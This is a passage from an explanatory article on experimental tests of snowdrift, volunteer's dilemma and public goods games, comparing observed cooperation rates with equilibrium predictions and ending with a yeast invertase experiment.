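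The snowdrift payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0, so b = 300 and c = 200. At this cost ratio of 2/3, the equilibrium share of cooperators is 50%, close to the observed rate. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 400, 300, 0 and −100, so b = 400 and c = 100, and the predicted share of cooperators in a one-shot game is zero. People cooperated more in the snowdrift game even though cooperation cost more relative to its benefit.

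The match with the snowdrift equilibrium may be a coincidence, because participants kept the same partner and could reward or punish earlier choices. Those who used strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, earned more in both games. Only the four highest scorers received money, so participants also had a reason to outscore others.

Few experiments have directly tested the shared-cost game in larger groups. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, placed students in groups of five, but the payoffs came from a two-player matrix, so the experiment does not show how five people would share a single job. Cooperation became rarer as the cost rose, and at a high cost about a fifth of groups had no cooperators.

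Weesie and Franzen tested the N-player game by mailing questionnaires to 850 students at the University of Berne, and 465 returned them with all control questions answered correctly. Each student faced one of twelve versions, which varied the group size, the cost, and whether volunteers shared the cost or each paid it in full. The benefit was 100 points, and the cost was 40 or 80. Students were told they would earn 10 Swiss francs per 100 points, but in the end everyone received 10 francs. The following table gives the results with cost sharing.

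| Cost ratio γ | Group size | Cooperators, observed | Cooperators, predicted | Failures, observed rate | Failures, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 66% | 75% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 41% | 40% | 12% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 22% | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 53% | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% | 13% | 32% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 29% | 6% | 6% | 61% |

The observed failure rates are calculated from individual choices, not counted from groups. At the lower cost, the snowdrift equilibrium predicted the students' choices well, especially in groups of four and eight. At the higher cost, students cooperated much more often than predicted, almost five times as often in groups of eight. Each row is based on only 37 to 45 students, so the small rise from 25% to 29% could easily be due to chance.

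In Weesie and Franzen's statistical model of all twelve versions, cost sharing roughly doubled the odds of volunteering, which is about what theory predicts. The predicted factor is exactly 2 for pairs and slightly less for larger groups.

### Why the predictions miss

Mistakes pull choices towards 50% from both sides, so they explain both why larger groups volunteered more than the equilibrium predicts and why some pairs volunteered less. Generosity should raise cooperation in every group, so it explains only the excess. In Weesie and Franzen's experiment, the prediction was above 50% only for pairs at the lower cost, and those pairs volunteered less than predicted. The rate was 66% instead of 75% with cost sharing, and 46% instead of 60% without it. Neither shortfall is statistically significant on its own, but Goeree and colleagues' pairs also volunteered less than predicted.

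Risk aversion has the same problem as generosity, because it should make players volunteer more often in every group, since volunteering guarantees a payoff of at least b − c. When Weesie and Franzen allowed for risk aversion, the fit improved, but their tests still rejected the model. Risk aversion may still play some part, since Kopányi-Peuker's volunteers were more likely to say that they wanted to secure earnings for themselves than that they wanted to make everybody better off.

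Inexperience could also matter. Kopányi-Peuker notes that players usually need time to learn a mixed equilibrium, and these participants chose only once. But in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, participants played 20 rounds, and larger groups failed less often than smaller ones.

Mistakes alone cannot explain the public goods results. In Barcelo and Capraro's experiment, a full contribution cost 5 cents in both group sizes, so players who contributed only by mistake would have contributed equally in both. They would also have contributed less than half their money on average, since contributing was the worse choice, but players in groups of 40 contributed 69%.

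Concern for others explains that increase. Suppose a player gives other players' earnings a weight of a, compared with 1 for their own. In the public goods game, contributing is worthwhile if a exceeds 1/(N−1), which is 1/3 in groups of 4 but only 1/39 in groups of 40. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 1/3 for any group size, so concern for others does not explain why cooperation fell in that game.

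Dislike of unequal payoffs could explain that decline. If everybody else cooperates, a defector in a pair finishes 40 cents ahead of the partner, but a defector in a group of eleven finishes only 13 cents ahead of each co-player. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, a player's utility falls by a fraction β of their average lead over the others. A player then prefers to cooperate if β is above 0.25 in pairs or 0.77 in groups of eleven. In the public goods game the threshold is 0.5 for both group sizes, so inequality aversion alone predicts no effect of group size there.

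Barcelo and Capraro show that a model with both motives predicts the right direction in both games, but it needs two free parameters. They prefer a "cooperative equilibrium" with no free parameters, in which players first forecast how the game would go if everybody tried to act as a team. It also predicts the right direction in both games, but the values it predicts are far off. It predicts contributions of 0% and 35% in the public goods game, and cooperation rates of 50% and 0% in the prisoner's dilemma.

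Players' expectations of each other may also matter. Li and Noussair describe conditional cooperation, the tendency to cooperate if and only if others do, as the most common behaviour in social dilemmas. This would make a public goods game more like a stag hunt, where cooperation is worthwhile only if enough others cooperate. In a volunteer's dilemma, a player who expects others to volunteer has less reason to do so, and most non-volunteers in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment gave this expectation as their reason.

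### Yeast in a flask

Experiments with microbes can track how a population changes over time, a part of the theory that one-shot games leave out. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) grew two strains of baker's yeast on sucrose. Cooperator cells make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into sugars the cells can use. Defector cells make no invertase and live on the sugars that escape from the cooperators, about 99% of what the enzyme produces.

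The researchers mixed the strains in different proportions and measured how the share of cooperators changed. Over a wide range of conditions, each strain spread when it was rare, and the two settled into a stable mixture, as in the snowdrift game. Raising the cost of cooperation reduced the cooperators' share.

The rules differ from those of the N-player snowdrift game, though. The flask was well mixed and the sugar was available to all the cells in it, so the whole population was in effect one group, not a source from which small groups were drawn. Cooperators that kept nothing extra would therefore have died out. They survived because they kept about 1% of the sugar, and a little extra sugar increases growth most when sugar is scarce. If growth rose with the square root of the sugar available, for example, 1% of the full supply would give a lone cooperator 10% of full growth, but it would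 add only 0.5% for a cell that already had the other 99%.

Normal yeast cells also adjust their strategy. They make less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so they cooperate mainly when few other cells do. A snowdrift player who knew the co-players' choices in advance would do the same.
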